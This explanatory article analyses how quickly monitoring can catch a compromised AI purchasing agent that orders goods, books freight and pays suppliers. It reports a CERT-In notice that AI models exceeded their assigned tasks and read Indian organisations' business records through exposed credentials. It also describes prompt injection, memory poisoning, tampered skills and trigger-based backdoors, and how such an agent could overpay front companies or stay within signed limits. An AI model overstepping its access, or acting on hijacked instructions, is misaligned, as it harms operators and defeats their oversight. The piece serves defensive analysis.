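# How quickly monitoring can catch a compromised AI agent that moves goods and money

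## AI agents that buy, ship and pay, and who watches them

An AI purchasing agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that places orders, books shipments or makes payments without a person approving each action. The operator is the company that runs the agent and owns the money and goods it moves. An agent is compromised when an outsider alters or takes over its instructions, tools, memory, model or credentials, so that it keeps working but for the outsider. The operator's loss then depends largely on how long the agent runs before someone notices and stops it. Nobody watches the agent as it works, so noticing depends on records.

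### One purchase and its records

A bicycle maker in the Netherlands, for example, might be running low on brake levers. Its agent asks four suppliers for quotes, picks one in Taiwan and orders 5,000 levers at €6 each. It books space on a container ship through a freight forwarder, a firm that arranges transport for others. While the ship is at sea, the agent tells a customs broker what the goods are, what they cost, where they come from and who will receive them. When the levers arrive, a warehouse worker counts them. The agent then compares the supplier's invoice with the purchase order and the count, a check that accountants call a three-way match. All three agree, so the agent instructs the bank to pay €30,000.

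| Step | Record | Who writes it | Who holds it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing a supplier | Quotes; agent's log; supplier's entry in the vendor file, with its bank account | Supplier; agent or purchasing staff | Operator, supplier |
| Ordering | Purchase order; order confirmation | Agent; supplier | Operator, supplier |
| Freight | Booking; bill of lading (the carrier's receipt for the cargo) | Agent; carrier | Carrier, forwarder, supplier, operator |
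| Customs | Export and import declarations | Supplier; broker, from the agent's data | Customs authorities, broker, operator |
| Delivery | Proof of delivery; warehouse count | Carrier; warehouse staff | Carrier, operator |
| Invoice | Invoice; result of the match | Supplier; agent | Supplier, operator |
| Payment | Payment instruction; bank statement | Agent; bank | Operator, both banks |

To detect a compromised agent, it matters more who wrote a record than who holds it. The agent writes records, or supplies the data for them, at nearly every step. If it is compromised, those records will still agree with one another because they all come from the agent. The warehouse count and the bank statement are better evidence because other people and systems produce them. Some records look more independent than they are. For example, a carrier usually copies the description of a sealed container's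 contents from the shipper, and customs officers open only a small share of containers.

No outsider sees the whole purchase. The bank knows the payee, the amount and perhaps an invoice number, but not whether the goods exist. The customs authority knows the goods and their declared value, but normally not which account received the money. People who launder money through trade or evade sanctions have long exploited this gap. Only the operator can compare the order, the count of goods received, the invoice and the bank statement, a job traditionally done by an accounts payable clerk. If the operator gives that job to its purchasing agent, the agent is checking its own purchases.

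### What companies hand to agents in late 2026

The consultancy McKinsey describes "category agents" for sourcing, which pull together a company's spending, market news and supplier performance, recommend suppliers and draft requests for proposals. *When Procurement Gets an AI Assist, Security Gets a New Attack Surface* (SecureWorld, 2026), a security trade article, cites McKinsey's estimate that these agents add 5 to 20 percent in value across procurement, and says they increasingly carry out sourcing steps on their own. It also reports that about 95 percent of distributors are exploring uses of AI, but fewer than 10 percent have a prioritised plan. Exploring AI can involve very little, so the 95 percent figure is weak evidence that agents already have authority to spend.

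Card networks are selling products that let AI agents pay. On 22 November 2026 Cuy Sheffield, the head of Visa's crypto unit, announced a new version of Visa CLI, a wallet for AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026). A month earlier, Mastercard had presented Agent Pay for Machines in *What happens when AI agents start paying each other?* (2026). Both networks want to handle payments between businesses as well as consumer purchases. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes them as competing to set the rules on who may authorise an agent to pay, as agents take over the execution of invoices between businesses.

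These announcements show that an agent can hold and use a means of payment. They are much weaker evidence of how many manufacturers let one agent run the whole sequence, and they don't cover freight or customs. The bicycle maker's agent therefore does somewhat more than the announcements document.

### How an agent proves it may pay

Ordinary online payment assumes that a person clicks "buy" on a website they trust. According to the overview page of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), when an AI agent buys instead, a merchant can't tell whether the user authorized that purchase, whether the request reflects what the user wanted, or who is responsible for a mistake. Google introduced AP2 in 2025 to try to answer these questions with signed documents.

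Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* those documents are mandates. A Checkout Mandate proves to the merchant that the agent may buy a particular basket of goods. A Payment Mandate proves to the payment side that the agent may pay for that same basket. When the buyer is present, the buyer looks at the finished basket and signs both. The autonomous mode is the one that matters for a purchasing agent, and it runs as follows:

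1. The agent drafts "open" mandates, which contain limits instead of a finished basket: for example, brake levers, from certain merchants, for at most €30,000.
2. A person reads and approves them on a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary deterministic code with no language model involved. The open mandates contain the agent's public key, which ties them to that agent, and AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish the task.
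3. The agent assembles a basket, and the merchant returns a signed version of it.
4. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that basket with its own key. Each includes a hash of the merchant's document, a short string computed from the text that changes if anyone alters the text.
5. The party that holds the card or account details, and the card network where there is one, check the Payment Mandate against the limits and release a payment credential. The merchant checks the Checkout Mandate against its own limits and the basket it signed, and starts the payment.
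6. Signed receipts go back to the parties, who can use them with the mandates as evidence in a dispute.

Where an agent handles the communication, the AP2 specification treats it as "a potential attacker" and requires all checking to happen in deterministic code. But the checks only compare a purchase with its limits, so a compromised agent that buys overpriced levers from a permitted merchant for €29,000 passes every one. The agent also drafts the limits that the person approves, and a hurried approver may sign limits that are far too wide. To prevent double spending, AP2 forbids an agent to present an open mandate again unless the previous attempt ended in a rejection. Other parties have to enforce this rule because the agent itself may be compromised.

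A different protocol, x402, handles payment. It is named after the long-unused web status code 402, "Payment Required". According to Stellar, a blockchain organisation, an agent requests something from a server, the server replies with a price, the agent authorises a payment in a stablecoin (a digital token pegged to a currency such as the dollar), and the server delivers. The agent needs no account, subscription or access key. The crypto exchange Coinbase launched x402 in May 2025, and Stellar says the protocol has since processed millions of payments. A foundation with 40 members took over its governance in July 2026 (Linux Foundation, 2026). x402 suits small purchases of data or computing better than the purchase of a container of levers, but an outsider who controls an agent with a funded wallet can empty the wallet without an invoice.

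Operators will probably use several such protocols at once. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts a stack of layers with no single winner. This makes monitoring harder, because different parties may hold evidence about one agent's spending in different formats.

### How an outsider takes over an agent

A language model receives both instructions and data as text, so a sentence hidden in a supplier's quote or on a web page can work as a command. This attack is known as prompt injection. Partway through an ordinary job, the agent may start to favour one supplier or replace the account number on a payment. The effect often ends with that job. A reviewer who looks only at the payment will find nothing odd about the agent, because the cause was in a document it read.

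Poisoned memory lasts longer because many agents keep notes between jobs, such as preferred suppliers, past prices and delivery habits. If an outsider plants a false note, the agent repeats the same wrong action week after week, long after the document that planted it is gone. Outsiders can also alter tool descriptions, the short texts an agent reads to decide which tool to use and how. An altered description can lead the agent to send data to the wrong place or fill in a wrong value, and staff may never look at these texts.

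Add-ons can bring malicious material into an agent from outside. SecureWorld, citing the security firm Bitsight, describes a February 2026 campaign called ClawHavoc, in which attackers planted hundreds of malicious "skills" in a public registry. Skills are small packages that extend what an agent can do. The malicious ones made up roughly 12 percent of the registry, and their number more than doubled within 15 days. They stole browser passwords, server keys and crypto wallets, so a single incident can involve both a tampered add-on and stolen credentials.

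A tampered model or software update reaches every operator that installs it. The agent may behave normally until a trigger appears, such as a particular supplier's name or an amount above a threshold, and then act for the attacker. Tests before installation will miss this unless they happen to include the trigger.

An outsider who steals an agent's credentials can place orders and make payments in its name without changing the agent. Company habits make this worse. SecureWorld reports a survey of security chiefs in which 21 percent of organisations still used shared credentials or broadly privileged accounts to govern their agents' access. When several agents share an account, investigators can't tell from the log which agent or person made a payment.

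The repair depends on how the agent was compromised. Cancelling a stolen key locks out a thief who has only that key, but it doesn't remove a false note from the agent's memory. So an operator who spots a bad payment may still not know what to fix.

### The Indian warnings of autumn 2026

In November 2026, the security press circulated a claim that AI attacks were making companies pay out money. *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (The Hacker News, 2026) drew on a notice from India's cyber agency, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In). The notice, dated 20 November and numbered CIAD-2026-0062 in CERT-In's *Advisories*, is worded more cautiously than the article's headline.

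In the payment incidents, attackers altered business records, or the approval relationships that determine payments, and then let the normal payment process run. The affected organisations included service providers for government-linked payments and platforms that pay vendors or partners. CERT-In points to gaps in independent verification, in the review of changes to records, and in reconciliation, the comparison of independent records of one transaction. It also reports that attackers used AI-driven intrusion tools for reconnaissance, credential attacks and break-ins, but that finding came from "separate threat-hunting activities", which the headline combines with the payment incidents.

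Other warnings do link AI to stolen money. Early in November, CERT-In reported an escalating campaign it calls Crafty Falcon, in which attackers use AI tools to automate break-ins at banks and other lenders. It connected the campaign with unauthorised transfers, according to IANS's *CERT-In warns financial firms as AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' cyberattacks escalate* (2026). The Hacker News also cites India's cybercrime centre, I4C, on AI-assisted attacks that led to unauthorised transactions of tens of millions of rupees.

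By CERT-In's account, no AI agent was itself compromised in the payment incidents. The attackers tampered with records, approvals and business applications, and in the Crafty Falcon attacks the AI belonged to the attackers. The incidents are still relevant because a paying agent that relied on an altered vendor file would have sent money to the same wrong accounts, even if nobody had tampered with the agent.

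In a 15 October notice, also in its *Advisories*, CERT-In found that AI tools had cut the time from first access to final impact from days to a few hours in one financially motivated campaign. Victims that made incomplete repairs suffered a larger attack within days. IANS adds that attackers increasingly choose weekends and holidays. If an attack begins on Friday night and takes four hours, a clerk's check on Monday morning comes too late.

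### Why a stolen password is easier to spot

A compromised AI agent is harder to spot than a thief using an employee's password. The thief usually logs in from a new device or an unexpected country while the employee is asleep, and the employee eventually notices a payment they never made. The compromised agent runs on the same server with the same valid keys, at any hour, as it always did. Its normal work includes finding new suppliers, changing order sizes and paying new accounts, all of which would look suspicious in a clerk's account. A bank that suspects a stolen password can phone the customer, but an operator who asks a compromised agent about a payment can't trust the answer.

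An operator can, however, log every document an agent reads and every tool it uses, which no company can do with a clerk. Software may also behave more consistently than people, making changes easier to notice. How much this helps depends on whether the agent can alter the log and whether anyone reads it.

A simulation gives a rough idea of how much harder it is to detect a compromised agent than an impostor. *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (Ogunsusi, 2026) added simulated agents with identities, spending limits and permitted purposes to synthetic payment data, then tested a detection system against five kinds of attack. The system caught every purchase outside an agent's permitted scope, every malicious delegation of authority, 99.77 percent of abnormal agent behaviour and 99.73 percent of impersonations, but only 72.27 percent of compromised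 agents.

The ordering is more credible than the exact figures, because detecting a breach of scope only requires comparing an action with a written limit, whereas a compromised agent can stay within its limits. The 72 percent figure depends on how Ogunsusi chose to make a compromised agent behave, and a patient attacker could be harder to detect. Adding data about the agents themselves to a model that already used purchasing behaviour raised the F1 score, which combines missed fraud and false alarms in one number, only from 67.49 to 69.46 percent.

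There is less evidence from live systems, but CERT-In's October notice provides some. Several AI companies told the agency that, during research and evaluation, their models had gone beyond their assigned tasks and read business records on Indian organisations' live systems. No outsider had hijacked the models, and they moved no money. They got in through credentials and connection settings that the organisations had left exposed. None of the organisations noticed; in every case the AI company found the access in an internal review and reported it. The sample is biased towards failures of detection, since an organisation that spotted and blocked an agent at once would be less likely to appear in such a disclosure.

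## Defining the detection delay

The detection delay runs from a compromised agent's first harmful action to when someone able to stop the agent recognises that action as harmful. Containment is the point at which the agent can do no more damage. Suppose the bicycle maker's agent pays the Taiwanese supplier €30,000 every Tuesday, and an outsider plants a false note in the agent's memory giving a new bank account for that supplier.

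| Date | Event | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 March | Compromise | The outsider plants the note |
| 10 March | First harmful action | The agent pays €30,000 into the wrong account |
| 11 March | First visible trace | The bank statement shows the account number |
| 31 March | Alert | Month-end reconciliation software finds that the number differs from the vendor file |
| 7 April | Human judgment | A clerk phones the supplier and learns that the account isn't theirs |
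| 8 April | Detection | The finance director, who can suspend the agent, reads the clerk's message and agrees |
| 9 April | Containment | IT staff suspend the agent and cancel its payment key |

The detection delay is 29 days, and containment comes a day later. By then five payments, worth €150,000, have gone to the wrong account.

Those 30 days consist of four waits: one day for a trace, 20 days for a check, seven days for a reviewer and two days for authority to act. The wait for authority falls partly inside the detection delay, because the clerk knows about the fraud on 7 April but can't suspend the agent.

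Splitting the delay this way shows an operator what to fix. If the reconciliation software ran every night, and everybody else took as long as before, containment would come on 20 March, after two payments instead of five. A faster computer would not bring containment forward. The wait for a check can also go on indefinitely. When AI models read the business records of the Indian organisations, the logs may well have held traces of it, but none of the organisations noticed.

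### The same case, measured six ways

Researchers on fraud, money laundering and computer intrusion all publish durations, but they start and stop the clock at different events.

| Statistic | Clock starts | Clock stops | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dwell time, in computer security | Compromise | Detection | 38 days |
| Duration, in surveys of company fraud | First fraudulent act | Detection | 29 days |
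| Period covered by a criminal charge | First charged transaction | Last charged transaction | 28 days |
| Response time of a security team | Alert | Containment | 9 days |
| Response latency of a monitor | Data reach the software | Software acts | Usually under a second |
| Breakout time, in computer security | Attacker enters one machine | Attacker reaches another | None |

The differences are small here because the fraud was short and began soon after the compromise. If the planted note had gone unused for a year, the dwell time would be 13 months, but the fraud duration would still be 29 days.

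Breakout time is the easiest of these to misread. It measures how fast attackers move, and it would be just as short if nobody ever caught them. The security company CrowdStrike puts the average at 29 minutes and the fastest case at 27 seconds, according to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike says attackers are moving through networks in under 30 minutes*. Comparing these figures with a survey in which company frauds lasted for months doesn't show that security teams catch attackers faster than auditors catch fraud.

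### Where the "three hours" comes from

ARTEX is a free set of AI agents, published for authorised security testing, that criminals and state hackers have used for real break-ins. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), attackers in "some intrusions" went from first targeting an organisation to privileged access, roughly an administrator's powers, in under three hours. PYMNTS's headline of 16 November 2026, *FBI Warns AI Hackers Need Three Hours. Can Companies Stop Them?*, is broader than the FBI's warning.

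The FBI credits the three-hour figure to another source, apparently Microsoft. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, had attributed it to the company three weeks earlier. Microsoft's own account, *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026), describes a group the company calls Storm-0940 and considers aligned with the Chinese state. Greig reports that the group gained privileged access within three hours in multiple instances, but that most of its targeting failed. Three hours is therefore the speed of some successful attacks, and nobody has published a typical figure.

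In the same campaign, the attackers broke into a backup service run by the software company ConnectWise and tried to get from there into its customers' Microsoft accounts. The FBI first wrote that this "enabled access to" more than 2,250 customer environments, but a later copy of the warning, in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), has "attempted sign-ins" instead. The later wording fits better with Kapko's report in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (2026) that Microsoft did not say how many customers the attackers compromised.

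Attackers have moved faster still. In an attack that Microsoft described in December, they queried an internet provider's subscriber records within seven minutes, according to ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP's Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026). Within 13 minutes they had planted hidden control programs on three more servers, as The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) also reports. Microsoft says AI assisted parts of the attack but doesn't call it fully autonomous.

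For a purchasing agent, most of the intrusion happens before the detection delay begins. An intruder who reaches the vendor file in three hours still has to wait for the next payment run to steal any money. If the agent has a funded stablecoin wallet, the operator doesn't get that extra time, because the intruder can transfer the money immediately.

### Waiting for permission to stop

The waits for a reviewer and for authority to act matter most in these fast intrusions. The FBI notes that ARTEX produces a lot of conspicuous traffic that may set off alerts, but the attack can be over before defenders coordinate a response. PYMNTS concludes that finance chiefs should remove the approval bottlenecks that delay containment.

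ConnectWise's public dates give a rough idea of how long a quick response takes. According to Kapko, Storm-0940 began targeting the company on 15 October. On 17 October, ConnectWise reported unauthorised application identities and shut down the backup service. About two days passed between first targeting and shutdown, which is very quick compared with most fraud but many times longer than three hours. The shutdown may not have fully contained the attack, because the attackers' AI agents had changed credentials inside some customers' own systems.

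Stopping also disrupted the service, which did not fully return until 28 October, according to Kovar (2026) in *ConnectWise CTO*. An operator that suspends its purchasing agent on a false alarm may miss a sailing or run out of parts, which is a decent reason to let only managers make that decision. But a clerk with strong suspicions then has to find a manager before the agent can be suspended.

The FBI's announcement of 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) ("super intelligence" is its term for AI), recommends that in this step software revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected systems automatically, with staff reviewing the action afterwards. But it recommends that no system that reads untrusted outside information, such as vendor invoices, be able to start a payment without human validation. The two recommendations are consistent,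 because an operator can restart a suspended agent more easily than get money back. The bicycle maker's agent reads quotes and invoices all day, so under the FBI's advice it could not pay anyone on its own.

Jason Bilnoski, a deputy assistant director in the FBI's cyber division, is calmer about the speed of attacks. CyberScoop reports that he told a conference that attacks still follow the same basic steps, and that organisations that get the basics right will help prevent intrusions. This is sensible advice about break-ins, but it helps less when a command is hidden in a genuine supplier's quote that the operator has asked its agent to read.

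### A monitor that answers in half a millisecond

Slow computing rarely delays detection. Walusimbi and Ssentongo (2026), in *An Autonomous AI Security Agent for Banking*, built a prototype that scores each payment and login session for risk, using the account's past behaviour, fixed thresholds and the pattern of money flowing between accounts. It responds within 0.427 milliseconds in 95 percent of cases. At the highest risk level it freezes the account and pages an analyst, who still has to read the alert.

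It does much worse at recognising redirected business payments, in which a fraudster, often posing as a supplier by email, gets a company to pay a new account. The measure is again the F1 score, calculated from precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of fraud that the monitor flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On redirected payments, the prototype scored 0.37 out of a perfect 1 using login sessions and only 0.06 using the transactions themselves. A score of 0.37 could mean that it catches 80 percent of the fraud but 75 percent of its alarms are false, or that it catches 25 percent of the fraud and 30 percent of its alarms are false. Redirected payments are hard to detect from the transactions because the amount looks normal and only the payee is new. A compromised purchasing agent could produce this kind of payment.

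These scores come from simulated data, and Walusimbi and Ssentongo plan to sell the system, so a real bank might get worse results. But the transaction scores for single types of fraud probably understate the prototype's performance. Its overall transaction score, 0.79, is higher than its score on any one type, which can only happen if the same alarms count against several types.

When a monitor misses a payment, the half millisecond no longer matters, and the operator has to wait for the next chance to notice. If the monitor had an independent 25 percent chance of catching each wrong payment, it would take four payments on average to catch one. With weekly payments, that is three weeks after the first wrong payment. The delay may be even longer, because a monitor that accepts a new account once may treat it as familiar the next time.

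### Does a faster agent get caught sooner?

A clerk who handles 20 transactions a day completes 5,000 in a working year of 250 days. An agent that handles 500 a day completes the same number in ten days. Whether the agent's speed helps the operator depends on what triggers detection.

If each transaction has a 1 in 5,000 chance of exposing the scheme, the clerk goes undetected for an average of 250 working days and the agent for ten. The agent's delay is 25 times shorter, but the loss is the same. If only a tip from a colleague or supplier can expose the scheme, and such tips take an average of 250 working days to arrive, the agent goes undetected for as long as the clerk and handles 125,000 transactions in that time. The agent then causes 25 times the clerk's loss, assuming the same share of transactions is harmful and they are of similar size.

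Most companies have both kinds of trigger. The hazard rate, the chance that a scheme still running is caught in the next day, is then roughly

h = p × n + c

where p is the chance that one transaction exposes the scheme, n is the number of transactions a day, and c is the daily chance of detection by anything that doesn't depend on volume. If these chances stay constant, the average delay is 1 ÷ h.

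| What can expose the scheme | Clerk, 20 a day | Agent, 500 a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transactions only | 250 days; 5,000 transactions | 10 days; 5,000 transactions |
| Calendar only | 250 days; 5,000 transactions | 250 days; 125,000 transactions |
| Both | 125 days; 2,500 transactions | 9.6 days; about 4,800 transactions |

When both triggers work, earlier detection mostly offsets the agent's speed. The operator catches a fast agent 13 times sooner than a slower one and loses about twice as much. The danger is a scheme that the transaction checks can't detect, because then only the calendar trigger can catch it.

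The usual triggers sort as follows, though some are mixtures.

| Trigger | Mainly driven by | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic match of order, delivery and invoice | Transactions | Runs on every invoice |
| Bank's payment monitoring | Transactions | Scores every payment |
| Warehouse count | Transactions | Happens at every delivery, but only after the voyage |
| Inspection of a fixed share of orders | Transactions | More orders mean more inspections |
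| Overspent budget or empty account | Transactions | Faster losses reach the limit sooner |
| Complaint from an unpaid supplier | Calendar | Waits for the invoice to fall due, though more victims mean more complaints |
| Monthly close | Calendar | Comes once a month at any volume |
| Annual audit | Calendar | Comes once a year |
| Tip from an employee or outsider | Calendar | Depends on people noticing and deciding to speak |

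A transaction-driven check can become calendar-driven when people have to carry it out. If the agent's 500 daily transactions produce 25 times as many alerts as the clerk's 20, and the same reviewer reads them, the delay depends on how long alerts wait in the queue. Similarly, an auditor who samples 50 transactions a year examines 1 percent of the clerk's work but only 0.04 percent of the agent's.

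The detection delay also depends on how often the attacker steals. If an outsider takes one payment a month through an agent that makes 500 transactions a day, the transaction checks have no more thefts to find than they would with a slow agent. The twenty-five-fold gain in speed therefore assumes that the attacker is greedy or in a hurry.

### Why a median is not enough

Surveys of company fraud usually give the median duration, the time within which investigators caught half of the known schemes. Suppose ten schemes last 2, 3, 5, 8, 10, 14, 30, 200, 700 and 1,500 days, and each costs its victim €1,000 a day. The median is only 12 days, but the two longest schemes cause 89 percent of the total loss. If better software halved the length of the seven shortest schemes, the median would fall to six days, but the total loss would fall by only about 1.5 percent.

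An operator comparing monitoring designs needs four numbers. For these ten schemes they are:

- **Median delay:** 12 days.
- **90th percentile:** 700 days, the time by which investigators had caught nine of the ten.
- **Share caught within a fixed time:** 70 percent within 30 days. The most useful cut-off is a real deadline, such as the last moment when a bank might recall a payment. Schemes that are still running belong in the total too, which makes this figure harder to flatter than a median of solved cases.
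- **Loss before containment:** €247,200 on average, assuming containment on the day of detection. This is the value of the money and goods that the scheme takes before the agent can do no further harm, before subtracting anything the operator later recovers.

Loss before containment is the only one of the four measures that reflects how fast the agent works. A clerk and an agent can have the same median delay, the same 90th percentile and the same share caught within 30 days while the agent loses 25 times as much.

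## What a compromised agent could do, and when each scheme leaves a trace

How long an operator waits for the first trace of a compromised agent depends on what the outsider uses the agent for. Criminals have moved money and banned goods through ordinary trade for decades, so investigators have catalogued most of the possibilities. They call the entries typologies, which are official descriptions of recurring methods of financial crime, drawn from cases. The main publisher of typologies is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. People place the orders in FATF's trade cases, so the typologies need some adapting before they apply to a software agent.

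### Moving money by misstating a trade

Suppose a drug dealer in Rotterdam owes a partner in Taiwan €15,000. The dealer's company buys brake levers worth €30,000 from the partner's company and pays €45,000 for them. The extra €15,000 settles the debt, while the bank sees a company paying an invoice and customs officers see a container of levers. Moving criminal value through trade is called trade-based money laundering, and inflating the price to do it is called over-invoicing.

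FATF and Egmont Group's *Trade-Based Money Laundering* (2020) describes several other methods. (The Egmont Group is a network of national financial intelligence units, the offices that collect banks' reports of suspicious transactions.)

- Under-invoicing sends value the other way. The seller charges too little, and the buyer resells the goods at full price.
- Over-shipment and under-shipment misstate the quantity instead of the price. In a phantom shipment, no goods move at all.
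- With multiple invoicing, the buyer pays more than once for the same shipment, often through different banks so that no single bank notices.
- Misdescribed goods are usually cheap goods that the seller invoices as expensive ones.
- In a third-party payment, someone with no visible connection to the trade settles the invoice.

Launderers also combine these methods. They may first ship a real load to test the customs checks and make the trade look genuine, then invoice several times for shipments that don't exist.

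Most of these methods need a buyer and a seller who collude. *Common techniques of trade-based money laundering*, part of a British government handbook, describes a case in which the suspects played both roles, writing purchase orders and invoices for goods that did not exist. An outsider who controls a company's purchasing agent can act as the buyer without the company's consent, and then needs only a seller, which can be a corrupt supplier or the outsider's own front company. A launderer overpays with criminal money and collects it abroad, whereas the outsider steals the operator's money by overpaying with it.

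### One overpriced order

The bicycle maker's honest order is 5,000 levers at €6 each. Suppose its compromised agent orders them from the outsider's front company at €9 instead:

value moved = (invoiced price − true price) × quantity = (€9 − €6) × 5,000 = €15,000

The front company buys real levers for €30,000, ships them, invoices €45,000 and keeps the difference. The three-way match passes because the purchase order and the invoice both list €9 per lever and the warehouse worker counts 5,000 levers.

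Only a price from another source can expose the scheme. The bicycle maker has quotes from other suppliers and the invoice for its last order, at €6. Both exist before the agent places the new order, so there is no wait for a trace. The old invoice is better evidence because the quotes arrive in the agent's inbox, and a compromised agent can choose to request them only from companies that the outsider controls.

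The outsider has to choose between stealing quickly and avoiding notice. The table shows how many orders it takes to steal €150,000, the amount the bicycle maker lost to the false bank account in the earlier example.

| Order of 5,000 levers | Unit price | Invoice | True value | Value moved | Orders to reach €150,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 percent too expensive | €6.60 | €33,000 | €30,000 | €3,000 | 50 |
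| 50 percent too expensive | €9.00 | €45,000 | €30,000 | €15,000 | 10 |
| Phantom shipment | €6.00 | €30,000 | €0 | €30,000 | 5 |

At one order a week, the 10 percent markup takes almost a year to detect. If honest quotes for levers also vary by 10 percent, no single invoice will look suspicious, and only the pattern over many orders will show that the agent always picks quotes at the high end of the range.

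The operator can spot a wrong price much more easily than its bank can. The bicycle maker knows exactly which lever it bought and what it paid last time. According to FATF and Egmont Group, banks often have only a vague description of the goods and struggle to estimate a fair price, and some goods have no public market price.

In the AP2 example, the agent could stay under the €30,000 limit by buying 3,333 levers at €9 each, for €29,997. This would reduce the theft to €9,999, but the factory would then run short of levers, and someone on the assembly line would ask why.

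### Getting goods and money past a ban

Sanctions evasion means getting round a legal ban by hiding who receives goods or money. Here the term includes evading export controls, which require a permit to sell sensitive goods abroad. FATF's *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes* (2025) is mainly about countries that want weapons of mass destruction. It groups the methods into four types: intermediaries, hidden ownership, virtual assets (such as cryptocurrencies) and misuse of shipping.

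An intermediary buys goods and sends them on to someone the seller would have refused to supply. In one French case, a company that supplied Iran's missile programme tried to buy composite materials from a French supplier through a company in a third country. A bicycle maker would be decent cover because it may buy carbon fibre anyway. Its compromised agent could order extra fibre, pay promptly and have the freight forwarder send part of the delivery to a supposed subcontractor abroad.

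The agent would approve a trading partner whose real owners are under sanctions. It has no need to hide the bicycle maker's own owners, who are genuine. FATF describes a food company in Senegal that bought machinery from a firm whose parent company in Pyongyang was on a United Nations sanctions list. A bank discovered the link after the firm cashed an unusual number of cheques, worth more than €300,000. Investigators found no evidence that the food company had known about the link.

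Virtual assets can cross borders instantly, but FATF points out that investigators can trace them on public blockchains. If an outsider empties an agent's stablecoin wallet, the theft leaves a trace almost at once, although it shows a wallet address and not a name. In a February 2026 paper on online fraud, FATF notes that criminals quickly convert stolen money into virtual assets, while tracing takes time and resources.

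Many ways of misusing shipping, such as repainting a ship's name or switching off its tracking signal, are beyond a purchasing agent's reach, but it can change paperwork. FATF describes a method in which cargo leaves port with a shell company as its official recipient, and once the cargo is at sea, someone amends the transport documents to send it elsewhere. An agent that books freight could request such a change with one message to the forwarder.

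### When the first trace appears

The table gives the first record that conflicts with each scheme. "FATF" in the last column means the timing comes from a FATF report. "Inferred" means the timing follows from the order of steps in an ordinary purchase, and no source has measured it. All the times show when a record exists, which may be long before anyone reads it.

| Scheme | What the agent would do | First conflicting record | Who holds it | How soon it exists | Basis for timing |
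| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over-invoicing | Order at an inflated price | Other quotes; earlier invoices | Operator, other suppliers | Before the order | Inferred |
| Under-invoicing | Sell surplus stock too cheaply | Price list; earlier sales | Operator | Before the sale | Inferred |
| Under-shipment | Pay for more goods than arrive | Warehouse count | Operator | At delivery, often weeks after the order | Inferred |
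| Over-shipment | Release more stock than it bills for | Dispatch count; next stocktake | Operator, carrier | At dispatch, or up to a year later | Inferred |
| Phantom shipment | Pay for goods that don't exist | Carrier's own booking records; missed delivery | Carrier; operator | On the supposed departure date; on the delivery date | Inferred |
| Multiple invoicing | Pay twice for one shipment | Payment ledger | Operator | When the second invoice arrives | Inferred |
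| Misdescribed goods | Accept cheap goods at a high price | Inspection of the contents | Operator | At delivery, or when a part fails | Inferred |
| Third-party payment, outgoing | Pay an account that isn't the supplier's | Bank statement; if the vendor file is false too, the supplier's reminder | Bank, operator; supplier | Next day; once the invoice is overdue | Inferred; FATF gives usual payment terms of 30 to 90 days after receipt |
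| Third-party payment, incoming | Accept a stranger's money for a real sale | Bank statement | Bank, operator | Next day | Inferred |
| Intermediaries | Order controlled goods and send them on | Conflicting papers in a permit application | Licensing authority | Before export | FATF, one case from 2021 |
| Hidden ownership | Approve a front company | Ownership register; bank's background check | Registry; bank | At approval if the register is accurate, otherwise at no fixed time | Inferred |
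| Virtual assets | Pay from a funded wallet | Public blockchain | Anyone | Almost at once | FATF, for the speed of transfer |
| Shipping, changed papers | Change the recipient after departure | Amended transport documents | Carrier, forwarder | During the voyage | FATF |
| Shipping, hidden position | Book cargo on a ship that hides its route | Gap or false position in the tracking signal | Tracking services, authorities | By the next day | FATF, one case from 2024 |

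For most schemes that take the operator's money, a conflicting record exists by the day of delivery. Whether that is soon enough depends on the payment terms. According to a banking group that FATF and Egmont Group cite, about 80 percent of the international trade that banks process is on open account, where the goods arrive before payment is due. On those terms, the operator can still refuse to pay when a container turns out to be missing or half empty.

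A compromised agent can remove this protection by agreeing to pay in advance. If the voyage takes five weeks, the outsider has the money for five weeks before the warehouse can report a problem. The change in payment terms leaves an early trace. FATF and the Egmont Group say that an importer who routinely pays cash in advance is likely to arouse suspicion. An operator could require a person to approve any order with advance payment, which would add little work if nearly all its trade is on open account.

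The intermediaries row relies on a case from the United Arab Emirates, where a company applied in 2021 for permits to export about $25,000 worth of inverters that were on the country's export control list. The bill of lading named the company as the shipper, but the sales document named a seller in another country. Officials at the nuclear regulator noticed the conflict while reviewing the application, and investigators later found that the supposed seller mainly traded in nuts. Customs officers seized the shipment.

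Detection can hardly come earlier than that, but it required someone to apply for a permit. If an agent describes controlled carbon fibre as ordinary packing material and never applies, the licensing authority has nothing to compare.

### The fruit exporters' unknown payers

New Zealand's financial intelligence unit received several reports about payments to fruit exporters. FATF and Egmont Group report, without giving calendar dates, that shell companies paid the exporters about $1.5 million over 18 months from Eastern European bank accounts. The fruit was real, and it went to South-East Asia.

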